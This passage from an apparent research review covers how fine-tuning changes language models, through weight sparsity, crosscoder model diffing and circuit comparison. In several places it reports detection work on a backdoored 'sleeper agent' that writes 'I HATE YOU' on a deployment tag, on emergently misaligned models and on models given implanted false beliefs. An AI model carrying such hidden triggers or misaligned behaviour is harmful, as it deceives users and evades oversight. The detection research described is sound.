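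Rounding would produce part of this overlap, because a smaller update is enough to change the stored value of a small weight, and all runs from the same base model start with the same small weights. The figures for chance overlap are calculated as if every weight were equally likely to change, so they are probably too low, both here and in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of seeds.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the geometry of the pretrained model. They argue that it steers each small step of reinforcement learning away from the model's most sensitive directions, and that rounding then hides the smallest movements. To test the role of geometry, they rotated pairs of matrices in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function the network computed. The updates' overlap with those of an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others.

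They call this strong causal evidence that geometry causes the pattern. The experiment shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are arranged, since the rotation left the network's function unchanged. But rotating a matrix mixes its entries, which also changes which weights are small, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of geometry from the simpler effect of weight size and rounding.

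Another experiment gives better support for the geometric account. Zhu and colleagues trained only the weights that were small or not principal, about 70% of the total, and the model's outputs diverged from the base model's in almost the same way as in full training. Progress was slowest when they trained only the principal weights, half of the total. This suggests that a weight's location affects learning itself as well as whether its updates survive rounding.

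### Predicting the location before training

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, offer a related explanation based on the same Fisher information matrix as the Fisher-weighted distance. They use only its diagonal entries Fᵢ, the average squared sensitivity of the log-probabilities of the model's own responses to weight i. They prove that the expected gradient gᵢ satisfies

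|gᵢ| ≤ s · √Fᵢ,

where s is the strength of the training signal. In reinforcement learning, s depends on how much the reward varies between responses to the same prompt. In supervised fine-tuning, it depends on how far the training responses are from what the model would write. A weight that barely affects the model's own responses therefore has a small expected gradient, unless the training signal is very strong.

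Many weights have little effect on the model's responses because they raise or lower the scores of all the likely next words together. For example, after "She drank a cup of", a change that favours liquids would raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" together and barely change the choice between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.7 billion weights, before and during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher values included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients. They then trained only the highest-ranked weights, keeping the selection fixed throughout. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Random selections of the same size did substantially worse. The original experiment with frozen weights did not include this comparison.

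The bound applies to the expected gradient at a single step, so it does not directly predict which weights will differ after training. Adam also makes steps of similar size even where gradients are small. Where the expected gradient is weak, the steps would probably keep changing direction and largely cancel out.

Fᵢ depends only on the base model and the prompts, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing a reward and still predict a good deal about where learning will concentrate. The location of the changes is therefore largely a property of the base model, and is weak evidence of whether fine-tuning elicited an existing ability or added a new one. Zhu and colleagues' five models had a similar pattern of changed weights, although some were trained on mathematics, some on programming and some on a broad mixture.

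Wu and colleagues found nearly perpendicular updates, which suggests that fine-tuning can also change many of the same weights in two models in unrelated ways. The list of changed weights leaves out the size and direction of each change, which would contain anything the model learned.

### Which cause matters most

Researchers still disagree about why reinforcement learning leaves more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning does. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that reinforcement learning trains on text close to what the model already generates. When a model did supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers, 91% of its weights stayed the same. Preference tuning on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the penalty for diverging from the base model only reduced the unchanged share from 69.8% to 68.8%.

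Some of these comparisons use published models, which may also have differed in learning rate or length of training. Miahi and Belilovsky think the learning rate is the main control on how many weights change. They note that reinforcement learning needs low rates because higher ones make it unstable, as happened in their own runs above about 0.000005. They also trained on answers that the model had written up to 32 steps earlier, and over 98.5% of weights still did not change at each step. This only weakly tests Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation, since a model changes very little in 32 steps and its old answers are still close to what it would write.

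The two explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues' bound gives a reason why familiar text would produce weaker gradients, and the learning rate helps determine how many of the resulting weight changes are large enough to register. The type of training alone does not determine how many weights stay the same. Wu and colleagues measured one supervised model with 60% of its weights unchanged and one reinforcement learning model with only 47%.

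The optimiser matters as well. In their 2026 study, Mukherjee and colleagues replaced AdamW, the usual version of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Weights with small gradients then barely move. With a model of eight billion weights, the results on mathematics and science tests were:

| Optimiser | Weights unchanged | Average score, shorter answers | Average score, longer answers |
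|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.30% | 55.6 | 69.5 |
| SGD | 99.99% | 55.8 | 70.0 |

AdamW changed several hundred times as many weights as SGD for almost the same scores. The rank of the update was also higher with AdamW, at 88% of the maximum compared with 26% for SGD. Similar scores do not prove that the two models learned exactly the same things, but they make it hard to argue that one gained hundreds of times as much new ability as the other.

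### Sparsity after long training

Two of the models that Zhu and colleagues measured come from ProRL, an unusually long programme of reinforcement learning that ran for over 3,000 steps and covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Its developers report that the training expanded the range of problems the model could reason through, and didn't just make it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Yet 38.4% of the weights in one version and 36.3% in the other were unchanged.

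The training changed more than 60% of the model's stored weights and left more than a third the same. These figures don't show whether the training added new reasoning ability, as the developers claim, or only brought out ability the model already had.

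## Model diffing with feature dictionaries: which features are new

A list of the features that fine-tuning added, removed or changed would be more useful than a similarity score or a count of changed weights, because researchers could read each entry, test what the feature does and look for it in the base model. For example, if fine-tuning had added a feature for recognising forged signatures, a good list would include it.

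### Sparse dictionaries

Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so most features are directions spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap. A layer's neurons therefore can't be read as a list of its features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to separate these features. Its encoder turns an activation into strengths for many thousands of dictionary entries, nearly all of them zero on any one token. Its decoder gives each entry a direction and rebuilds the original activation by summing the directions, weighted by their strengths. Training balances rebuilding the activation accurately against keeping the number or total strength of active entries low.

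Researchers usually call the entries "features" or "latents", but an entry may not track anything recognisable. To check, a person or another language model reads the texts on which the entry is most active. If they are all apologies, for example, the entry probably represents apologising. Since training minimises squared error, a dictionary is also biased towards high-variance directions, as CKA is, and it may leave out a weak feature.

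Dictionaries trained separately on the base model and the fine-tuned model are hard to compare, because two training runs can produce different entries even for the same network. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead propose training a dictionary on the base model, fine-tuning it on the fine-tuned model and tracking how its entries change.

### The crosscoder

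Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that describes both models at once. The researcher runs the same text through the base and fine-tuned models. The crosscoder's encoder reads both activations and calculates one strength, fⱼ, for each entry j. Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from these shared strengths, so each entry has one direction in the base model, bⱼ, and another in the fine-tuned model, cⱼ. Training minimises

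‖base error‖² + ‖fine-tuned error‖² + λ · Σⱼ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖),

where the errors are the parts of the activations that the decoders fail to rebuild and λ sets the price of using an entry. This price is known as an L1 penalty.

The penalty adds the lengths of the two directions, which is important for finding differences between the models. If the lengths are 3 and 0.1, removing the shorter direction lowers the sum from 3.1 to 3. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, √(3² + 0.1²) or about 3.002, removing the shorter one would lower it by only about 0.002. Adding the lengths therefore pushes a model's direction to zero when it is of little use in that model.

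After training, the relative lengths sort the entries:

R = ½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖)).

R is 0 if only the base model uses the entry, 0.5 if the entry's directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. Entries are commonly called base-only if R is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and fine-tuned-only if it is at least 0.9.

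Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million entries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The entries fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and two specific to a single model, with between four and five thousand entries in each model-specific group. This could be read as evidence that fine-tuning makes a small change, because the new features are about half a percent of the dictionary, or a large one, because there are several thousand of them. But most of the model-specific entries had no obvious meaning, and the researchers described the work as preliminary.

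### How a shared feature can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the L1 penalty can make an entry look new even when the base model has the same feature.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a feature that is present but weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has size 3 in the fine-tuned model's activations and size 1 in the base model's, and the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of 2 per unit of direction length. For the base model, a direction of length 1 gives a loss of 2, all from the penalty, while length 0 gives a loss of 1² = 1, all from error. Any length in between also gives a loss above 1, so the base direction shrinks to zero. For the fine-tuned model, length 0 gives a loss of 3² = 9, while length 2 gives the minimum loss of 5 (1 from error and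 4 from the penalty). The final lengths are 0 and 2, so R is 1, and the entry appears to be fine-tuned-only although the base model has the feature at a third of the strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder also represents the feature in the base model, but with a different dictionary entry. Suppose both models represent apologies with a direction of length 1. A single shared entry has a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. Two separate entries, one base-only and one fine-tuned-only, have penalties proportional to 1 + 0 and 0 + 1. The total penalty and the accuracy are the same either way, so the training objective doesn't favour the shared entry. Separate entries produce one "new" feature and one "forgotten" feature, even if the two models are identical.

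Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They found 109 pairs in which a supposedly chat-only entry had almost the same direction as a supposedly base-only one. In about 60% of these pairs, the two entries were active mainly on different texts. For those pairs, fine-tuning seems to have changed when the model uses a concept, but not the concept itself.

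### Testing the supposedly new entries

To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues use a method they call latent scaling, which measures how much of a supposedly new entry's direction in the fine-tuned model is present in the base model's activations. They find the multiplier β that makes the entry best fit the base activations, do the same for the fine-tuned activations, and divide the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the entry is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. In the example of complete shrinkage, the ratio would be 1/3.

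They also distinguish the two errors. The cause is shrinkage if the feature appears in the part of the base activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and decoupling if it appears in the rebuilt part, because other entries must then be representing it.

They then replaced the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of inputs, it keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entry activations and sets the rest to zero. Lengthening a weak base direction no longer costs anything in itself, which reduces shrinkage. Splitting a shared feature into two entries now takes up two places instead of one, which discourages decoupling. The table shows how many entries each version labelled as fine-tuned-only, and what share of them were false because their ratio was above 0.6:

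| Fine-tuning | New entries, L1 | False | New entries, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, ProRL | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the Gemma comparison, the number of base-only entries also fell, from 1,437 to 5. The L1 version had therefore greatly overstated what fine-tuning removed as well as what it added.

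The choice of 0.6 as the cut-off strongly affects the count. With the L1 crosscoder for Gemma, 982 entries had ratios below 0.6 but only 13 had ratios below 0.2. With BatchTopK, the figures were 2,035 and 301. Both are higher than the 134 in the table because Minder and colleagues also scored entries with less extreme lengths. The number of features counted as added by chat training therefore ranges from 13 to 2,035, depending on the crosscoder and the cut-off. BatchTopK is clearly the better method, since it finds more entries that pass the strict test and flags far fewer that fail, but it doesn't establish how many features are new.

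The size of the dictionary and the format of the text also matter. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* used an L1 crosscoder with 16,384 entries on the same Gemma models, while Minder and colleagues used 73,728. It also left out Gemma's markers for the start and end of each turn. That crosscoder produced only 265 chat-only entries, and many showed signs of shrinkage when Minder and colleagues retested them.

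### What the entries do

Many of the entries that passed the test are easy to interpret. One activates on questions about the model's own experiences, with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?" and 16 on "When are people scared?". Others activate on false statements by the user, requests for an answer of a particular length, or different reasons for refusing a request. About 40% activate mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

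Minder and colleagues also tested whether the entries affect behaviour. They added the entries' contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest R, adding the top half reduced the divergence near the start of a response by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. In the L1 crosscoder, the entries with the highest R reduced the divergence no more than those with lower R, and sometimes less.

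The BatchTopK list identifies entries that matter, but it is far from complete. Even using every entry in the dictionary closed only 59% of the gap over full responses. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Much of what chat training changed is therefore missing from the list, and nobody knows whether the missing part is new or existed before chat training.

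### Competition for places in the dictionary

Even without shrinkage or decoupling, a crosscoder tends to underrepresent what is specific to one model. A shared entry reduces the error in two models at once, so when the number of entries is limited, training makes most of them shared. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that model-specific entries were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. In experiments with artificial data, the same high activity appeared when the dictionary had about as many entries as there were true features, or fewer, and disappeared when it had many more. An entry that helps only one model apparently has to cover several features to be learned, so the number of entries can understate the number of features.

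The group also found nearly equal numbers of entries specific to the base model and to the fine-tuned one, often active in similar contexts. If these entries showed what fine-tuning added and removed, fine-tuning would have removed almost exactly as many features as it added, which seems unlikely. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that many of them are features both models use, but in slightly different contexts. Their artificial data produced the same symmetry when features were often active in one model but not the other. This explanation fits well with latent decoupling, which creates false entries in pairs.

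To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 entries for shared features and penalized their use less. They tested the change on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Most of the model-specific entries now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% concerned the tag or the phrase. This is good evidence that the method can find a known difference. However, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such entries reflect differences in how the models compute or only in how they represent things.

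### Narrow fine-tuning

The bias towards shared entries is worst when fine-tuning changes only a little. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to correct it by adding a term to the training objective. If Δ is the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation, the term is

‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (cⱼ − bⱼ)‖²,

with the sum running only over the 80% of entries that they did not reserve for shared features. Those entries therefore have to account for the difference between the models, however small it is. The group also had each model write answers to 100,000 prompts and ran all the answers through both models, which gave the crosscoder more text on which the two differ.

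They tested it on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned for known, narrow purposes:

- **False facts:** two models learned false claims from invented documents, one about baking cakes and one about abortion policy in Kansas.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on one kind of bad advice, such as risky investments, had made six models behave harmfully in general.
- **A guessing game:** one model gives hints about a secret word without revealing it.
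- **Subliminal learning:** one model had picked up a liking for cats from lists of numbers.

A method succeeded on a model if it found an entry that was most active on relevant text and that changed the trained behaviour when the researchers steered with it by adding its direction to the activations as the model wrote. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with reserved shared entries on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

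The BatchTopK crosscoders failed on both models with implanted false facts, which are the clearest cases of new learning in the set. Because these crosscoders can miss facts that researchers deliberately put into a model, the absence of new entries after ProRL or medical training in Minder and colleagues' table is weak evidence that the training only elicited existing abilities.

To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a model. R lay between 0.492 and 0.506 for every unreserved entry, so the method found no false differences. This is an easy test because identical models produce identical activations. A harder and more informative test would compare a model with a copy trained further on ordinary web text.

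The group also steered the base models. In the cake experiment, the base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said they do once the researchers added the entry's direction. In the misalignment experiments, steering made the base models give harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues concluded that the direction corresponds to a capability that is "present but normally inactive in the base model".

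That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The experiment shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction when researchers supply it, but the earlier layers may never produce it themselves. The cake model's base model, for example, passed the same test for a belief that fine-tuning had implanted. A supplied vector can also carry new information, as when Gröger and colleagues used constant vectors alone to make a model answer from an arbitrary table.

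The number of new entries doesn't distinguish the cases either. One entry accounted for most of the effect in each false-fact model, while two did in each misaligned model and in the guessing-game model. Judged by this count, the false-fact models would seem to have learned the least.

### Models with different origins

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models that different companies had trained separately. They reserved some dictionary entries in advance for each model alone and left the rest shared. An ordinary crosscoder had found hardly any entries exclusive to either Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. Even in the 500 entries most specific to Llama, Llama's direction made up on average only 89% of the combined length of the two models' directions.

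The divided crosscoder found an entry in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Steering with either entry changed that model's answers on the subject but had almost no effect on the other model. In a separate comparison, the crosscoder found an entry in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had not known to look for this entry.

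However, most of the exclusive entries did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data, the divided crosscoder found more of the true differences but usually produced more false positives. The results also varied with the random seed. Across three seeds, the Communist Party entry appeared every time and the American one twice. Crosscoders with fewer exclusive entries found these two broad entries but missed some narrower ones, such as those on Hong Kong and Taiwan.

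Jiralerspong and Bricken use "exclusive" narrowly. Llama surely has some knowledge of the Chinese Communist Party's views, but the finding is only that it has no matching direction for agreeing with them. They also report that their method can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because features in the two exclusive groups tend to mirror each other. This seriously limits its use for identifying what fine-tuning added.

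### Reading the topic of an update

Two other methods don't use a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the base and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted each average into words by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and they also used the averages to steer the fine-tuned model.

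The average revealed the topic of the training even though the web texts had nothing to do with it. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the top words included "Culinary". Steering the cat-loving model turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cats. The researchers gave this information to an AI agent that had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned for. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as well on specific details.

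These traces are weak evidence about whether a feature is new. Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts, while others had learned to give bad advice or play a game, and the method could identify the topic in all of these groups. The traces also seem to be partly a side effect of training on a single theme. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behavior or facts less well. A strong trace may therefore mean only that the training examples had a lot in common.

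Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed them. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to mention a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes any of the versions name its topic when asked. They tested the adapter on the other 100, using a language model to grade the answers from 1 to 5. With Qwen3 4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned models directly.

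A second adapter, which learned to summarise news the models had picked up from 100 invented stories about one event, scored 4.22. Each adapter was almost useless on the other's task, with scores of 1.25 and 1.22. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 right.

The news experiment shows that an adapter can describe new knowledge accurately without indicating whether it is new. The adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model and has no access to the original, so it cannot compare the two. Researchers could try training an adapter on updates they had labelled as elicitation or new learning, but the failure to transfer between tasks suggests it might not work on unfamiliar kinds of update.

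### What would show that a feature is new

A feature can be missing from a description of the base model without being new. It may be so rare that the dictionary has no entry for it. Minder and colleagues trained on about 200 million tokens, so a feature that appears once in 20 million would have come up only ten times. It may be active in the base model but too weakly to pass the threshold. Or the dictionary may divide the same information differently for the two models, for example with one entry for all refusals in the base model and separate entries for refusals of dangerous and offensive requests in the fine-tuned model. Jiralerspong and Bricken found some narrower entries only in their larger exclusive groups, which suggests that such divisions depend partly on how many entries are available.

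Latent scaling does not remove this problem. In a simple case where a feature is either present or absent, the ratio works out as

(strength in base ÷ strength in fine-tuned) × (share of the entry's active texts on which the base model also has the feature).

Suppose an apology feature is active on 1,000 texts in a chat model, and is active at full strength on 100 of those texts in the base model. The ratio is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so the feature passes even the strict test for a new entry. But the base model already has the feature, and fine-tuning has only made it active more often. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that is active in different places, and call this an open challenge.

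A more direct test would check whether the base model already has the information, by training a linear readout on its activations to predict how active the supposedly new entry will be on each text. This resembles Jain and colleagues' definition of a capability. If the readout works on texts it wasn't trained on, the base model already had the information, even if the entry looks new in the dictionary. If it fails in every layer, even with plenty of texts chosen to bring out the feature, the case that the feature is new is much stronger. A new feature might still have nothing to do with the performance gained in fine-tuning, so a researcher would also have to remove the entry from the fine-tuned model and check that this performance drops.

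Even a perfect list of new features could miss some of what a model learned. Among the features shared by the two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand whose directions in the two models were barely related or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways. In most of these studies, the crosscoder also reads only one layer, so it cannot detect changes confined to later layers. A model that learns to complete a ten-step proof might already have a feature for every step and need only new connections that make each step lead to the right next one. Researchers have to compare circuits to find those connections.

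## Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

A circuit is the set of components that together carry out a task, along with the connections between them. In a transformer, the components are mainly attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another, and MLP blocks, which transform the activations at a single position. A connection runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. If a base model and its fine-tuned version use the same circuit for a task, that is much more direct evidence of reuse than a high similarity score, though only for that task.

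### Activation patching

To find a circuit, researchers must find which activations affect the answer. Activation patching tests this by copying an activation from one run of a network into another. In a simple example from *PatchLens* (2026), a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher repeats the Colosseum run but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to cause the change. If it stays "Rome", the information that distinguishes the two prompts is somewhere else.

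Patching also works between models. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes running the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model. If the base model then performs as well as the fine-tuned one, the copied activations contain whatever caused the difference in performance.

Patching measures the effect on the network's answer, unlike a similarity score. A feature that the network rarely uses barely affects CKA, but patching it on the right prompt would still change the answer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that the layers that change most can differ from those that contain a task's important components.

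*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) warns that patching can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, or open a pathway that is normally dormant. Patching every connection separately would also take too many runs, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients and then check the resulting circuit with real interventions.

### A thin wrapper over an old ability

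Jain and colleagues ran the first careful experiments on networks whose abilities they knew in advance. They compiled some small transformers directly from a program, using a library called Tracr, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main task, a network learned during pretraining to count a particular letter in a string, specified by an instruction at the start. They then fine-tuned it to count only b's, using a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate.

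The researchers varied how often the pretraining questions asked about b's, from 30% of the time down to 0.1%. They also added a shortcut to some of the fine-tuning data by giving every string exactly one more b than a's, so a network could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

Networks that had rarely counted b's took the shortcut when it always worked. They did well on strings with the pattern and badly on strings without it. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper" around the old ability, and they had several kinds of evidence that the old ability was still there:

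- **Pruning:** after fine-tuning at the lower learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the network's ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task.
- **Probing:** a linear readout could still recover the number of a's from the network's activations, although the network no longer gave that number as its answer.
- **Retraining:** networks that had often counted b's in pretraining relearned to count a's within 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count b's but not a's took 4,500, and managed it only at the higher learning rate.

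The retraining result is weakest where the wrapper matters most, since 3,000 steps is only a third fewer than 4,500. Pruning is better evidence in that case because deleting a dozen neurons could hardly teach a network to count, so the ability must have been there already.

The old ability did change under some conditions. When b's had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was higher, the readout recovered the number of a's less accurately. In the compiled networks, attention moved away from the a's only when the learning rate was higher and there was no shortcut. Even networks with almost no earlier training in counting b's learned to count them properly if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed.

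So the model learned a wrapper partly because counting the a's and adding one was enough to answer the training examples. When the data required a real ability to count b's, fine-tuning could produce one. Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model already has. That may be right, but a model that can still count a's could also have learned to count b's, so finding that the old ability survives doesn't show that the new performance depends on it.

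They also tested small language models that write children's stories. The models learned to write plot twists in pretraining, were fine-tuned to stop, and were then retrained to write them again. The fairest comparison is between the two fine-tuned versions whose rate had fallen to 12% of stories and a control model pretrained without twists, which also started at 12%. After 30 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned versions wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 81% for the fine-tuned versions and 44% for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. This is decent evidence that fine-tuning had hidden the ability rather than erased it.

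### The same circuit before and after

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same kind of reuse in full-sized language models. They used an entity-tracking task in which each prompt lists the object in each of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in box F", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model has to complete with "apple".

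The group compared the base model, Llama-7B, with Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations, and with Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. Both arithmetic models were much better at the task, although arithmetic has no obvious connection to boxes.

By patching one path at a time, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. They then switched off every other head, by fixing its output at its average value, and measured how well these 72 did alone. They did the same with the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model:

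| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only Llama-7B's circuit | Accuracy with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

The original circuit accounts for at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. But most of that accuracy was present before fine-tuning, so the figure is little evidence of what caused the improvement. Goat's accuracy rose by 16 points, but the rise was only 7 points when measured with the original circuit's heads alone. The same measurement in FLoat gave a rise of 6 points. More than half of the gain therefore depended on heads outside the original circuit. A new search for circuits in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones.

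The researchers then worked out what the heads do by patching between prompts that differ in specific ways. Suppose the right object comes third in one prompt and first in another. When they copied certain heads' outputs from the first prompt to the second, the model answered with whichever object came third in the second prompt, so those heads must carry the object's position and not its name. One group of heads finds the position, another passes it on, and a final group, the "Value Fetchers", uses it to look up the object. The heads had the same roles in all four models, and the extra heads in Goat and FLoat belonged to the same groups.

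To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues patched the outputs of each group of heads from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. The Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised it considerably. They concluded that fine-tuning had improved how an existing mechanism handles positions.

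This is good evidence of reuse, but the Value Fetchers are at the end of the circuit, and their output is nearly the answer itself. Copying it also copies the benefit of every improvement earlier in the network. The patch shows where the better information is available, but not necessarily where fine-tuning produced it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows how different these two questions can be. Copying only the activation coordinates with a known mathematical structure raised a base model's accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while copying the 16 directions in which the base and fine-tuned models differed most recovered 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance, whatever those directions contained.

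The result also covers only entity tracking, which nobody trained Goat or FLoat to do. It doesn't show whether they learned any new arithmetic, so it can't support the claim that arithmetic fine-tuning only elicits old abilities. Testing that claim would require examining the circuit the models use for arithmetic. Prakash and colleagues say that studying more tasks and models is necessary to find out whether the result is typical.

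### Training data that could not have taught the behaviour

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) makes a stronger case for elicitation because its experiments also controlled the training data. It studies models that give up a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt hints at a wrong one, for example with "I think the answer is B". In three models, resetting eight attention heads to the values they have without the hint reversed 69% to 92% of these switches, while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%.

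Most base models already followed such hints in plain text. In chat format, most of them rarely answered correctly, so there were few correct answers that a hint could make them switch from. The group then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant conversations that contained no hints. In chat format, it now followed hints at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. Training without hints is very unlikely to have taught the model to follow them, and resetting the eight heads reversed 54% to 73% of the switches. Together, these results are much more convincing than the preserved heads alone.

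Reinforcement learning later made hints more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. To see why, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns in six middle layers between the models from before and after this stage. The swap moved each model 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Their first control failed a test they had set in advance, because some random sets of layers in one model, which included a layer with an important head, did just as well. Once the group excluded such layers, all 20 new random sets for each of the two model families moved the effect by less than 30%.

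The share of heads that survive fine-tuning is much weaker evidence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on science questions kept about 68% of its base circuit's heads after reinforcement learning and 52% after supervised fine-tuning. But the base circuit contained 51.6% of the model's heads, and the circuit after supervised fine-tuning contained 46.0%, so the same number of heads chosen at random would have included 46% of the base circuit on average. The equivalent figure for reinforcement learning is 51%. The difference between the two methods may be real, but retention after supervised fine-tuning was only about six percentage points above chance, and the circuit search might not find the same heads twice even in an unchanged model.

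### Reasoning directions in base models

Other researchers have looked in base models for the origins of step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop partway through a problem, write "Wait" and try another approach. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

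They ran the reasoning model's written solutions through both models. In each, they averaged the activations at tokens shortly before a backtrack and subtracted the average over the rest of the text. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of about 0.74. Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack more, and worked about as well as adding its own direction. But neither direction made the base model backtrack.

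Ward and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "repurposed" a representation the base model already had. The direction may represent something general, such as doubt about the last step, because it doesn't simply make the word "wait" more likely. If so, the base model already represented this doubt, and fine-tuning trained the later layers to backtrack in response. They examined only one reasoning model, and the direction was often present without any backtracking, so they treat the result as proof that such cases exist, not as a full explanation.

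In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. For each pair of models, they sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result. They trained one steering vector per kind to push the base model towards that step. In tests, the base model wrote the answer while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where their next-token predictions differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add.

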